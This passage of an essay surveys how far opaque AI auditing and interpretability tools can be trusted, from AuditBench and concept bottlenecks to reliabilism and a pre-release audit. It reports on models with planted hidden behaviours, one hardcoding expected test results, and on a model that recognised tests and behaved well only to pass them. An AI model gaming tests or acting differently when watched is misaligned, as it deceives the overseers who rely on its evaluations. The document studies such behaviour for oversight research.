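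The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied text openings, had the target continue them, and gave the agent all the results, without examining the target's internals. Tools that read or changed the target's activations did worse overall. Steering the target towards honesty cut success to 22.3%, partly because the target then reported faults it didn't have.

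Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can find the right evidence without helping its user. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Checking only the tool would have given too favourable a result, because the conclusion also depends on whoever uses it.

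The results varied with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave unusually clear traces, so natural cases could be harder than any of these.

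The figures matter most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and her method finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still 4.5% (0.042 / 0.942). If her method finds them only 22.2% of the time, the chance is 8%. AuditBench's score doesn't show how often false alarms occur, because a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success.

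### When methods agree

For most models and most questions, there is no planted answer. In *How can we trust opaque systems?* (August 2025), the philosophers Schuster and Boge argue that consistency is then generally the only way to make an explanation more trustworthy, and they propose two criteria for consistency.

Explanatory robustness requires that methods with the same goal give the same explanation of the same model or decision, within some tolerance, and different explanations where the models or decisions differ. Explanation method robustness requires that a single method explain similar cases similarly and dissimilar cases differently. Schuster and Boge want researchers to establish explanation method robustness for each method before they compare methods.

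If two methods both attribute a bank model's refusal of a loan to the applicant's income, their agreement is some evidence for that explanation, unless both also give income as the reason for an applicant whom the model refused because of her age. Telling cases apart therefore matters as much as agreeing. Some of the attribution maps described earlier fail to tell cases apart, and two such maps could agree perfectly just by tracing the outline of the same bird.

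Applying the criteria takes a good deal of judgement. Somebody has to choose the tolerances, find a way to compare a heat map with a list of weights, and decide which cases count as similar. Two cases are similar only if the model's outputs are similar as well as its inputs. So when replacing a word with a synonym changed both the autoencoder features and GPT-2's prediction, the features did not necessarily fail the test for similar cases, because a different explanation may have been correct.

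Schuster and Boge say the criteria are necessary but not sufficient. They accept that methods can agree and all be wrong, and they leave the question of how often explanations that meet the criteria are right to later experiments. Two reader models trained on the same summaries, or two AI judges with the same blind spot, could meet the criteria in most cases and still make the same mistakes, so agreement belongs at the bottom of the table. Agreement is most useful when the methods would fail in different ways, as when researchers investigating the Russian replies went from a verbalizer's descriptions to a file of mistranslated training data.

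### What a check can leave out

Even a proof establishes only the property someone chose to prove. The 95.31% guarantee for the four-number models doesn't cover the other 787,000 inputs. The models were right on nearly all of these, but a model with a hidden wrong answer to one particular sequence would receive almost the same guarantee. Only trying every input would be sure to expose that answer, and a language model has too many possible inputs to try them all.

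A check can also test the wrong property. For example, someone might prove that a readable stand-in for a model keeps the same features active when the input is reworded. Ladner and Althoff point out that a stand-in with the same harmless features always switched on would pass this test whatever the model was doing, so they also require the stand-in to match the model's computation. But even a close match could lack a feature for some unsafe concept, and an auditor would then never see that concept. The tool that proposes claims can also omit something important. A checker tests only the claims it receives, so it would miss a hidden aim that a reader model's claims leave out.

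*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, makes the most ambitious use of the proposer and checker argument. Gross and colleagues cite it as part of the motivation for formal proofs. The paper calls for a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Both the AI system and whatever finds the proof can stay opaque.

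With an insulin pump, for example, the world model describes how a dose changes a patient's blood sugar, the specification sets a lower limit for blood sugar, and the proof covers every sequence of readings, including ones that no trial would have produced. Testing can't cover every sequence. An AI system could also pass tests by behaving well only when it detects signs of one, but this wouldn't work against a proof.

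Sceptics doubt that the approach extends much further. The proof is about the model of the world, so it doesn't protect a patient whose kidneys clear insulin more slowly than the equations allow. For a general assistant, someone would have to define harm formally and describe how people respond to advice, and no one knows how to do either. An AI system could write the world model, but a model detailed enough to be accurate might be too large for people to check. The specification and the proof would then rest on another opaque component.

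A defender can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution, for example by allowing for every plausible rate at which a body clears insulin. Stating the assumptions formally also lets a doctor dispute them one at a time, which she can't do with a network's weights. This argument works well for insulin pumps, because doctors know roughly what range to allow. But if the range has to include everything a person might do after reading an assistant's answer, hardly any answer would be provably safe.

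## Can models and explainers be built so that every part is readable?

People need outside checks on opaque parts because they can't read them, so some researchers try to build parts that people can read. Models built this way often lose little accuracy when they predict from a table of well-chosen variables. Nobody has built a language model this way at anything close to the current scale, and some designs that look readable place the readable part between neural networks.

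### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it. A completely faithful explanation would compute the same thing as the black box, so the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a reader usually can't tell which cases those are.

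Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models work the same way. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A linear model of COMPAS could therefore use race even if COMPAS doesn't.

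She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read as they stand. She also suggests a possible rule against deploying a black box for certain decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

The argument is strongest against explanations meant to substitute for the whole model. An explanation that answers a single question, such as whether a decision would change if the applicant were ten years older, can be entirely correct. The compact proofs about small transformers guaranteed a minimum accuracy even though the explanations they relied on left out much of the network.

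### Rule lists and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin gives this example, which a program called CORELS learned from data on arrests in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
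3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the list has similar error rates to COMPAS on these data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Fewer inputs also mean fewer typing mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73), compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

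CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. A list of three rules with a 35% error rate would score 0.38 and beat a list of ten rules with a 32% error rate, which would score 0.42. The search is complicated, but readers don't have to follow it to read the resulting list. Anyone can see, for example, that the list treats a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman, and can object to that.

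An additive model gives each variable its own contribution and adds the contributions up. Here is an invented one for the risk that a borrower will default:

| Variable | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | None: −1.0 | One: +0.5 | Two or more: +1.5 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Under 30%: −0.5 | 30% to 70%: 0 | Over 70%: +1.0 |
| Length of credit history | Under 2 years: +0.8 | 2 to 10 years: 0 | Over 10 years: −0.6 |

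The model starts from −1. An applicant who has missed one payment, uses 80% of her limit and has 12 years of history gets −1 + 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.6 = −0.1. The function σ, which also turns a probe's sum into a number between 0 and 1, converts this total to a 48% risk. If she cut her usage below 30%, her total would be −1.6 and her risk 17%. The model's weakness is that high usage adds the same 1.0 whether or not an applicant has missed payments, unless the designers add a separate term for the combination.

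Some additive models use only small whole numbers. One that Rudin describes predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds one point for being 18 to 24 at release, subtracts one for being 40 or over, and adds up to three for past arrests. A 20-year-old with no past arrests scores 1, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 50%, while a 45-year-old with none scores −1, which corresponds to 11.9%.

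### What readability costs, by type of data

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but an additive model won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison on 13 datasets, the additive model did slightly worse than the black boxes. All these results come from tables whose columns already mean something to people.

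Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. When data are limited and noisy, many models fit them about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. By the same reasoning, there should be less reason to expect a simple one where the data leave little uncertainty about the answer, because fewer models will do well.

A single pixel means nothing by itself, so listing an image model's inputs doesn't make it readable. Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Such a network might classify a bird as a sparrow partly because its head looks like a particular sparrow's head. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from, and that they use the comparisons to compute their answers. A neural network still measures the similarity,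 though, so a person can see which two heads it matched but not whether it matched them by colour or shape.

### Concept bottlenecks

Another way to make an image model readable is to have it identify concepts in the image before it makes its final prediction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one network to predict human-chosen concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray, and a second model to predict the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that concept's value and get a new prediction.

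The researchers used ten concepts for knees and 112 for identifying 200 species of bird. They trained the two parts independently, in sequence (the second part learning from the first part's outputs), or jointly.

| Model | Knees: error in severity grade | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| In sequence | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

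Using the concepts did not lower accuracy on knees and lowered it by 2 to 7 percentage points on birds. But only the list of concepts is readable. A large neural network finds the concepts in the image, and in the knee model, a small neural network then turns them into a grade.

The concepts may not mean what their names suggest, either. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same training labels, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. A network could do well on such labels by recognising a crow and then outputting the usual labels for crows. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that learned concepts did not seem to correspond to anything meaningful in the image. That finding relied on attribution maps, which have problems of their own, but later experiments tested the concepts more directly.

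### Information that leaks through the names

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested a model with just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both concepts was always no. A model that used only those answers would get 50% right, but theirs got 69%.

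This was possible because the concept network gave probabilities instead of plain answers. It might give a 9 a 3% chance of being a 4, because the shapes are similar, and a 0 only a 0.1% chance. The second network can learn that a 3% chance of being a 4 tends to mean an odd digit. Someone reading the concepts would see two numbers close to zero and could not tell how the model got its answer.

The researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, in which the model's version of a concept carries more information about the final answer than the true concept does. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the answer depended on three independent facts, but the model had concepts for only two. Knowing those two facts exactly allows an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so it must have been passing on information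 about the third fact through its concepts for the other two. Correcting one of its concepts by hand could therefore also erase information about something else.

A natural remedy is to round each concept to yes or no. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that such a model can't leak, by definition, if its concepts are learned separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about an image. Ten such concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, which could be enough to tell 200 species apart whatever the concepts are called. Rounding is still a useful test, because if a model's accuracy falls sharply afterward, the model was probably relying on more than its concepts' names suggest.

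### Turning a network into code

If a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model, one might try to produce such an explanation and use it instead. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a program that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. These networks process a list one item at a time and keep a short list of numbers as memory.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, and checks whether the memory takes only a limited set of values that could stand for bits or whole numbers. If so, it can list what the network does in every state, search for short formulas that fit the list, and write them as code.

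Michaud and colleagues extracted code from a network that had learned to add binary numbers. The network had four memory states, which represented two bits: the current output digit and the carry. The code adds the two incoming digits to the carry and sets the new carry to 1 if the total is more than 1. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), it starts from the right with 1 + 1 = 2, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The next total is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so it writes 0 and carries 1 again. It then writes the last 1, which gives 100, or 4. Children learn to add the same way. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the code works for any binary numbers, so people can trust the code without relying on the network.

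MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, asked to write a program from example lists, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4 Turbo got only a couple of short lists and three attempts, while MIPS started from a network trained on far more data. But MIPS used no language model at any step, so no opaque component produced the explanation.

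Some of its failures were near misses, where noise in the network put a few wrong whole numbers in the list of states. Others came from networks that stored information in continuous values, as they did when finding the most common number in a list.

Code isn't always easy to read, either. Without the step that simplifies the weights, a program for adding up the last five numbers was full of constants such as 198, −187 and 483. With that step, the program just stored the five numbers and added them.

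None of the networks needed more than 81 numbers of memory, and 16 needed only one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has 4,096 numbers at each layer for every token. Michaud and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

### Language models with most weights at zero

A language model might be easier to read if each neuron had only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers of this kind on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

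They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and keeping everything else severely harmed performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model used it.

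The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

People read these circuits themselves, without a language model to label the parts, and used what they learned to make testable predictions. One circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Suppose it calls for two when the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. In 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the model would be expected to close just one, which is wrong. Gao and colleagues found that long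 lists did cause this mistake, even in ordinary models of similar ability. They could also make the model close too many brackets by putting unmatched ones in a comment.

Interpreting a circuit took about a day, though, and the team tried only three, picked because they looked simple. They were confident in their interpretation of the quotation-mark circuit but found the circuit that tracks a variable's type only partly interpretable. The parts of the bracket circuit also have hundreds of connections to the rest of the model, and those connections probably do other things.

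The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, but the team has not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones, and hope to reach about the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

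A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. The share of *nonzero* weights explained matters most because the paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, nearly all the weights count as interpretable even if nobody understands the rest. The paper also notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining every weight would not necessarily explain the model.

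Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two with small translators between their activations at each layer, then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark. When they translated this change into the ordinary model's activations, that model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other type of mark. A second experiment, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

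This brings back the problem Rudin described, because the sparse model is a separate explanation that may be wrong about the model people use. For complex behaviour, Gao and colleagues also expect the circuits to be so large that researchers may need automated interpretability to understand them. Researchers might then be using an opaque model to interpret the transparent one.

### A reader model with named concepts in the middle

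Reader models like activation oracles normally pass an activation straight into a language model. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied the bottleneck idea to these models in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. For each token, an encoder scores 32,768 concepts, using the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe, and keeps the 16 highest. A decoder, a lightly modified copy of the target model, then answers questions using only those concepts. The encoder isn't given the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to it.

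The concepts were learned in training, and no person chose them. The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together on web text, with the decoder predicting the next few words from the concepts active in the preceding words. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, assumed about its user. Finally, an automated pipeline named each concept, so the names come from an opaque component and can have any of the faults described earlier for feature labels.

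The decoder receives numbers, not the concepts' names, so it would give the same answers if every name were wrong. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the names are right. In one example, the target assumed that its user was male, and the relevant concepts were "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". A reader can guess how these relate to the user's gender, but the names alone don't explain the answer.

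The limit of sixteen concepts per token is also looser than it sounds. A message of 50 tokens can pass on 800 concepts, each with its own strength, and the design doesn't stop those strengths from leaking information as the probabilities did in the odd-or-even experiment. Huang and colleagues point out that training makes the concepts legible to the decoder, which they call a very rough proxy for a person.

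The concepts can also leave out too much. The researchers gave the target a hard mathematics question and a secret hint containing the answer. When they asked how it had found the answer, the target tended to invent a clever trick. The decoder revealed the hint most often when the researchers removed the concept layer and gave it the activations directly, although they had trained it only with the layer in place. With the layer, the decoder did better when trained on more text, but the scores for how well the names fit began to level off after about 100 million tokens.

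The layer's main benefit is that people can inspect the concepts behind an answer. When the target refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder said that the target was worried about legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a name that mentioned legal contexts, which Huang and colleagues take as independent support. However, the full name begins with "tokens like '.'", and their example request ends with a full stop, so the concept might have been active because of the punctuation. Checking how often it is active on harmless requests with the same punctuation would help settle this.

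A second case is more convincing. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what the target was considering, the decoder mentioned dates or times about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Reading the numbers as dates would explain the mistake, since 9/11 comes after 9/9. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons in Llama corrected such errors, so this explanation doesn't depend on the decoder or on the names of its concepts.

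## Is proven reliability enough for trust, or must the method itself be understood?

Nobody has made a current language model readable, so anyone who uses one as a judge, a monitor or a reader of activations has to decide how far to trust something they can't follow. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that a good record can justify trust without any account of the mechanism. Shen's examples are doctors, who rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with new pacemakers, who check their own pulse at first and gradually stop.

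A pacemaker patient can at least check the device against her pulse. An auditor trying to find out whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing an aim its developers would reject) usually has nothing comparable to check the method against.

### Reliability without understanding

In *Grounds for Trust*, the philosophers Durán and Formanek (2018) defend what they call computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They wrote mainly about simulations but think much of the argument applies to other uses of computers. They accept Humphreys's point that nobody can survey every step of a long computation, and conclude that the reasons for trusting one must come from outside it.

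Durán and Formanek list four sources of reasons to believe a method is reliable. Verification and validation check whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements. Robustness analysis checks whether quite different models give the same result. The other two sources are the track record of similar methods and the knowledge of experts, which they consider rather weak because it can be idiosyncratic. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, apply the view to medicine and argue that reliability gives doctors a reason to trust an AI system's output even when nobody can explain it.

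Shen goes further. In Shen's account, trust always concerns a particular task, such as finding fractures in one hospital's x-rays, and a model's trustworthiness is a probability:

P(the model succeeds at the task | evidence about its behaviour)

Anyone who can run the model at will can collect this evidence, so seeing inside the model is unnecessary. Shen argues that seeing inside usually isn't sufficient either. Programmers test their own code even though they can read it, and doctors want trials of a drug even when they have a good theory of how it works.

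Shen accepts that looking inside a model can help, especially in finding faults. If an image model recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, people can work out, without collecting more pictures, that it will probably fail on sauce without a spoon. Learning that a model relies on sensible features is much weaker evidence that it will do well.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good example for the view that proven reliability is enough for trust. Durán (2026) notes in *Beyond Transparency* that it can be accurate at the scale of atoms even when no similar structure is known. Biologists can compare its predictions with shapes determined by experiment, so they can measure how often AlphaFold is right without understanding how it makes its predictions.

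### What a good score can hide

Durán doesn't think high accuracy is enough to make a system reliable. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal. Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán describes as classifying about 95% of the faces correctly, although AUC measures ranking. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised the photos.

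Durán argues that nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal based on this network's output, however accurate it is. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances. The labels recorded which people had convictions or were wanted by the police, so the score shows only that the network could tell two sets of photos apart. A deception probe could have the same fault. If all its deceptive training examples came from role-playing prompts, a near-perfect score might show only that it detects role play.

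Besides technical performance, Durán therefore considers whether the system's concepts fit established science and whether the wider research community has accepted its results after debate and attempts to replicate them. How people built and tested the system matters too. Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to stop a software fault from harming a patient. A reviewer could have found these problems without following the software's calculations.

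Humphreys also objected to reliabilism on the grounds that some mistakes are too rare to affect an error rate but serious enough to destroy trust. Durán has since replied to this objection. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 requests. A tester who tries 3,000 independent requests has about a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), but a service handling a million requests a day would have about 100 disasters in that time.

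A track record also covers only the conditions in which it was collected. Shen describes early medical models that did well on one hospital's data, which led developers to conclude wrongly that the models would do well elsewhere. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it might prevent a model from working in new settings or make it harder for clinicians and machines to decide well together. This framing seems useful because it makes the value of understanding depend on what could go wrong without it.

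### Where the chain of checks ends

If a method's reliability comes from checks, somebody can ask whether the checks are reliable. In Durán and Formanek's example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated gives worthless results if its starting positions come from a faulty random-number generator. Traditional reliabilists say that a person can know something through a reliable method without knowing that the method is reliable, but Durán and Formanek say that researchers who rely on a checking procedure should have reasons to think it works. This requirement produces a chain of checks, and they admit they can't say where it ends.

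In the audit of the model with a planted aim, the chain of checks is fairly short. It ends with two people who knew what the researchers had planted and whose grades the AI grader had to match. It is reasonable to stop there, even if nobody understands how the grader works. When a model may have developed an aim that nobody planted, the chain can't end this way, because nobody knows the correct answer beforehand.

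Astronomers face a similar difficulty. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) discusses the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines signals from radio telescopes around the world. The data are so sparse that many very different images fit them, and nobody can observe a black hole more closely to check which is right. Analysis is also slow (the image published in 2019 used data from 2017), so astronomers would like to speed it up with machine learning.

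Doboszewski and Elder think scientists can establish the reliability of an opaque method even here, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks. Where such checks exist, they see little need to make the method explainable. They worry more about the simulations of hot plasma that astronomers use to interpret observations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because these simulations are opaque and may be biased. Some uses of machine learning would inherit those problems, much as a verbalizer can inherit the biases of the model that wrote its first training summaries.

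### When there is no answer key

The commentator on "uninterpretable interpretability" would trust a tool less the more complex it is, but accepts that validation is what matters. People can trust a complex system such as AlphaFold because others have validated it. But nobody can validate a tool's answer to the most serious questions, such as whether a model is scheming. For those questions, complexity is a proxy for the number of ways the tool could go wrong. A probe, for example, can give a wrong verdict, but it can't generate a made-up explanation, as a verbalizer can.

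Preferring the simpler tool is a sensible default when two tools have had equally little testing, but simplicity is a crude measure of how far to trust a tool. The logit lens is one of the simplest tools, and it didn't help find the planted rules in the Pando experiment. The commentator doesn't want researchers to give up complex tools and thinks they are most useful for suggesting hypotheses.

Understanding the tool might not answer the question either. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) examines what scientists can learn about the world by explaining a model trained on it. Suppose a network reliably predicts storms, and a faithful explanation shows that it uses the barometer. Scientists still wouldn't know from this what causes storms, because barometers don't cause them.

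Oh and Jin argue that no improvement in reliability or faithfulness would close this gap. Reliability measures how well the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works the way the world does. Oh and Jin do not object to using a reliable model for prediction, but claims about mechanism need evidence from outside the model, such as an established theory, a similar system whose workings are known, or an experiment on the phenomenon. Even treating the explanation as a hypothesis worth investigating requires some outside support.

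In oversight, the phenomenon is the target model. A probe might accurately predict when the target will cheat, and a person might understand every weight in the probe, yet the cheating could come from a different process that tends to occur at the same time as the one the probe detects. Researchers have an advantage over meteorologists because they can change the target's activations and see what happens.

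### Testing the claim instead of the tool

In reply to the commentator, one reader distinguished the complexity of a tool from the testability of a claim. The reader had been studying a small transformer that processes text one character at a time, and had looked directly at the weights that determine what an attention head copies. One pattern strongly favoured repeating quotation marks, and another raised the score of ")" when the head attended to "(". The reader concluded that the model had learned the rules for quotations and parentheses.

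The weights were readable, but both conclusions drawn from them were wrong. In a simple test, the reader ran a few sentences and looked at where the model attended. One pattern turned out to come from continuing sequences that had appeared earlier in the text. The other just attended to the latest bracket, without tracking how many were still open. The reader adds that the test only observed attention and didn't change anything, so a stronger test might overturn the new explanations too.

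Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) makes a similar case. The company's interpretability team had given up fully reverse-engineering networks as its main goal, and now recommends choosing a task with an objective result, trying the simplest methods first, and adding complexity only when they fail. When the aim is understanding, the task can be to test a prediction that might turn out false. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with them.

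The team learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It now thinks it relied too much on scores for how accurately the autoencoders reproduced activations and how few features they used. It learned more from testing specific predictions. For instance, it expected classifiers built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

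Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that this is an unstable compromise, and that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a score. The worry is reasonable because a score can rise for the wrong reason. Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could do perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. A test supports a claim only if the result would probably have been different had the claim been false.

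It is also hard to say what "this model isn't scheming" predicts. The reader who studied the small transformer concedes that claims about scheming may not be directly testable. But some narrower claims can be tested. For example, if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, weakening that recognition should make it behave worse.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind describes a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate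 rose to about 8%.

This is awkward for Shen's view, because Anthropic could run the model as often as it liked, which Shen considers sufficient for evaluating trust, and still got misleading results. Shen could reply that the model always responds in the same way to the same input, so the fault was in the test inputs, which didn't resemble real ones closely enough. In principle, better inputs would have revealed the problem. But Google DeepMind thinks it is very difficult to write sufficiently realistic inputs, at least in the long term, and changing the activations was a practical way around this.

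The case doesn't show that complete understanding is necessary. Google DeepMind stresses that the researchers had a highly incomplete picture of the model's inner workings. Their tool was a list of numbers to subtract, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

The meaning of the 8% is less clear, because subtracting a direction could disturb the model in other ways. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Subtracting random directions of the same size would be a useful comparison. Even so, the result is a good reason not to accept the original 0%. A rate that stayed at 0% would also have been weaker evidence of safety than it looked, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem of test recognition.

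Whether outsiders can check such a result depends on their access. Shen distinguishes people who don't know a model exists, people who can run it only in a limited way, people who can run it at will, and people who can also understand its internals. A researcher who uses a company's model through a web application with usage limits is in the second group. She couldn't repeat the original tests at scale or subtract anything from the activations. Her confidence in the 8% would depend on her confidence in Anthropic, and Shen treats trust in the people behind a system separately from trust in the system.

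### Are people any less opaque?

Defenders of opaque tools often point out that human judgement is opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions are held to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) offer some support, suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Emma Young (2022), in an article for the British Psychological Society, reports that the team attributes this to people wrongly believing they understand how others decide.

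In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes an argument with two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent.

Even if the first premise is true, the second looks doubtful. People can copy a model, rerun it on the same case and change its activations, none of which they can do to a judge. If models are easier to make transparent than people, it is reasonable to ask for more transparency from them. A single model may also decide millions of cases, so a fault in it can do more damage than the same fault in one person. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should meet higher standards than people in some situations.

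Oversight depends more on whether the overseers make the same mistakes than on whether each one is opaque. A second reviewer that misses the same errors as the first adds almost nothing, as with the pairs of AI judges described earlier, and even models from different companies share some mistakes.

People's judgments aren't fully independent of one another either, since persuasive tricks such as jargon swayed verdicts in the debates about a detective story. But people sometimes disagree where models don't, as the Thai bar examiners did on points the grading rules left open.

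A person can be a useful check on a model even if we can't fully see how she reasons, as long as her mistakes differ from the model's. Reading a fluent AI explanation may make her mistakes more like the model's, which is another reason for her to write down her own verdict first. Published rates of agreement between people and AI judges don't show how well people catch a model's mistakes, because two judges who are wrong about the same cases also agree.

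### Leads, alarms and declarations of safety

How much evidence a tool needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a verbalizer only suggests where to look, a false lead wastes the time it takes to check. If one lead in ten is right and each takes two hours to investigate, each real finding takes about 20 hours, which could be well worth it to discover why a model answers English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer doesn't need proven reliability for this use, as long as nobody treats the absence of a lead as evidence that nothing is wrong.

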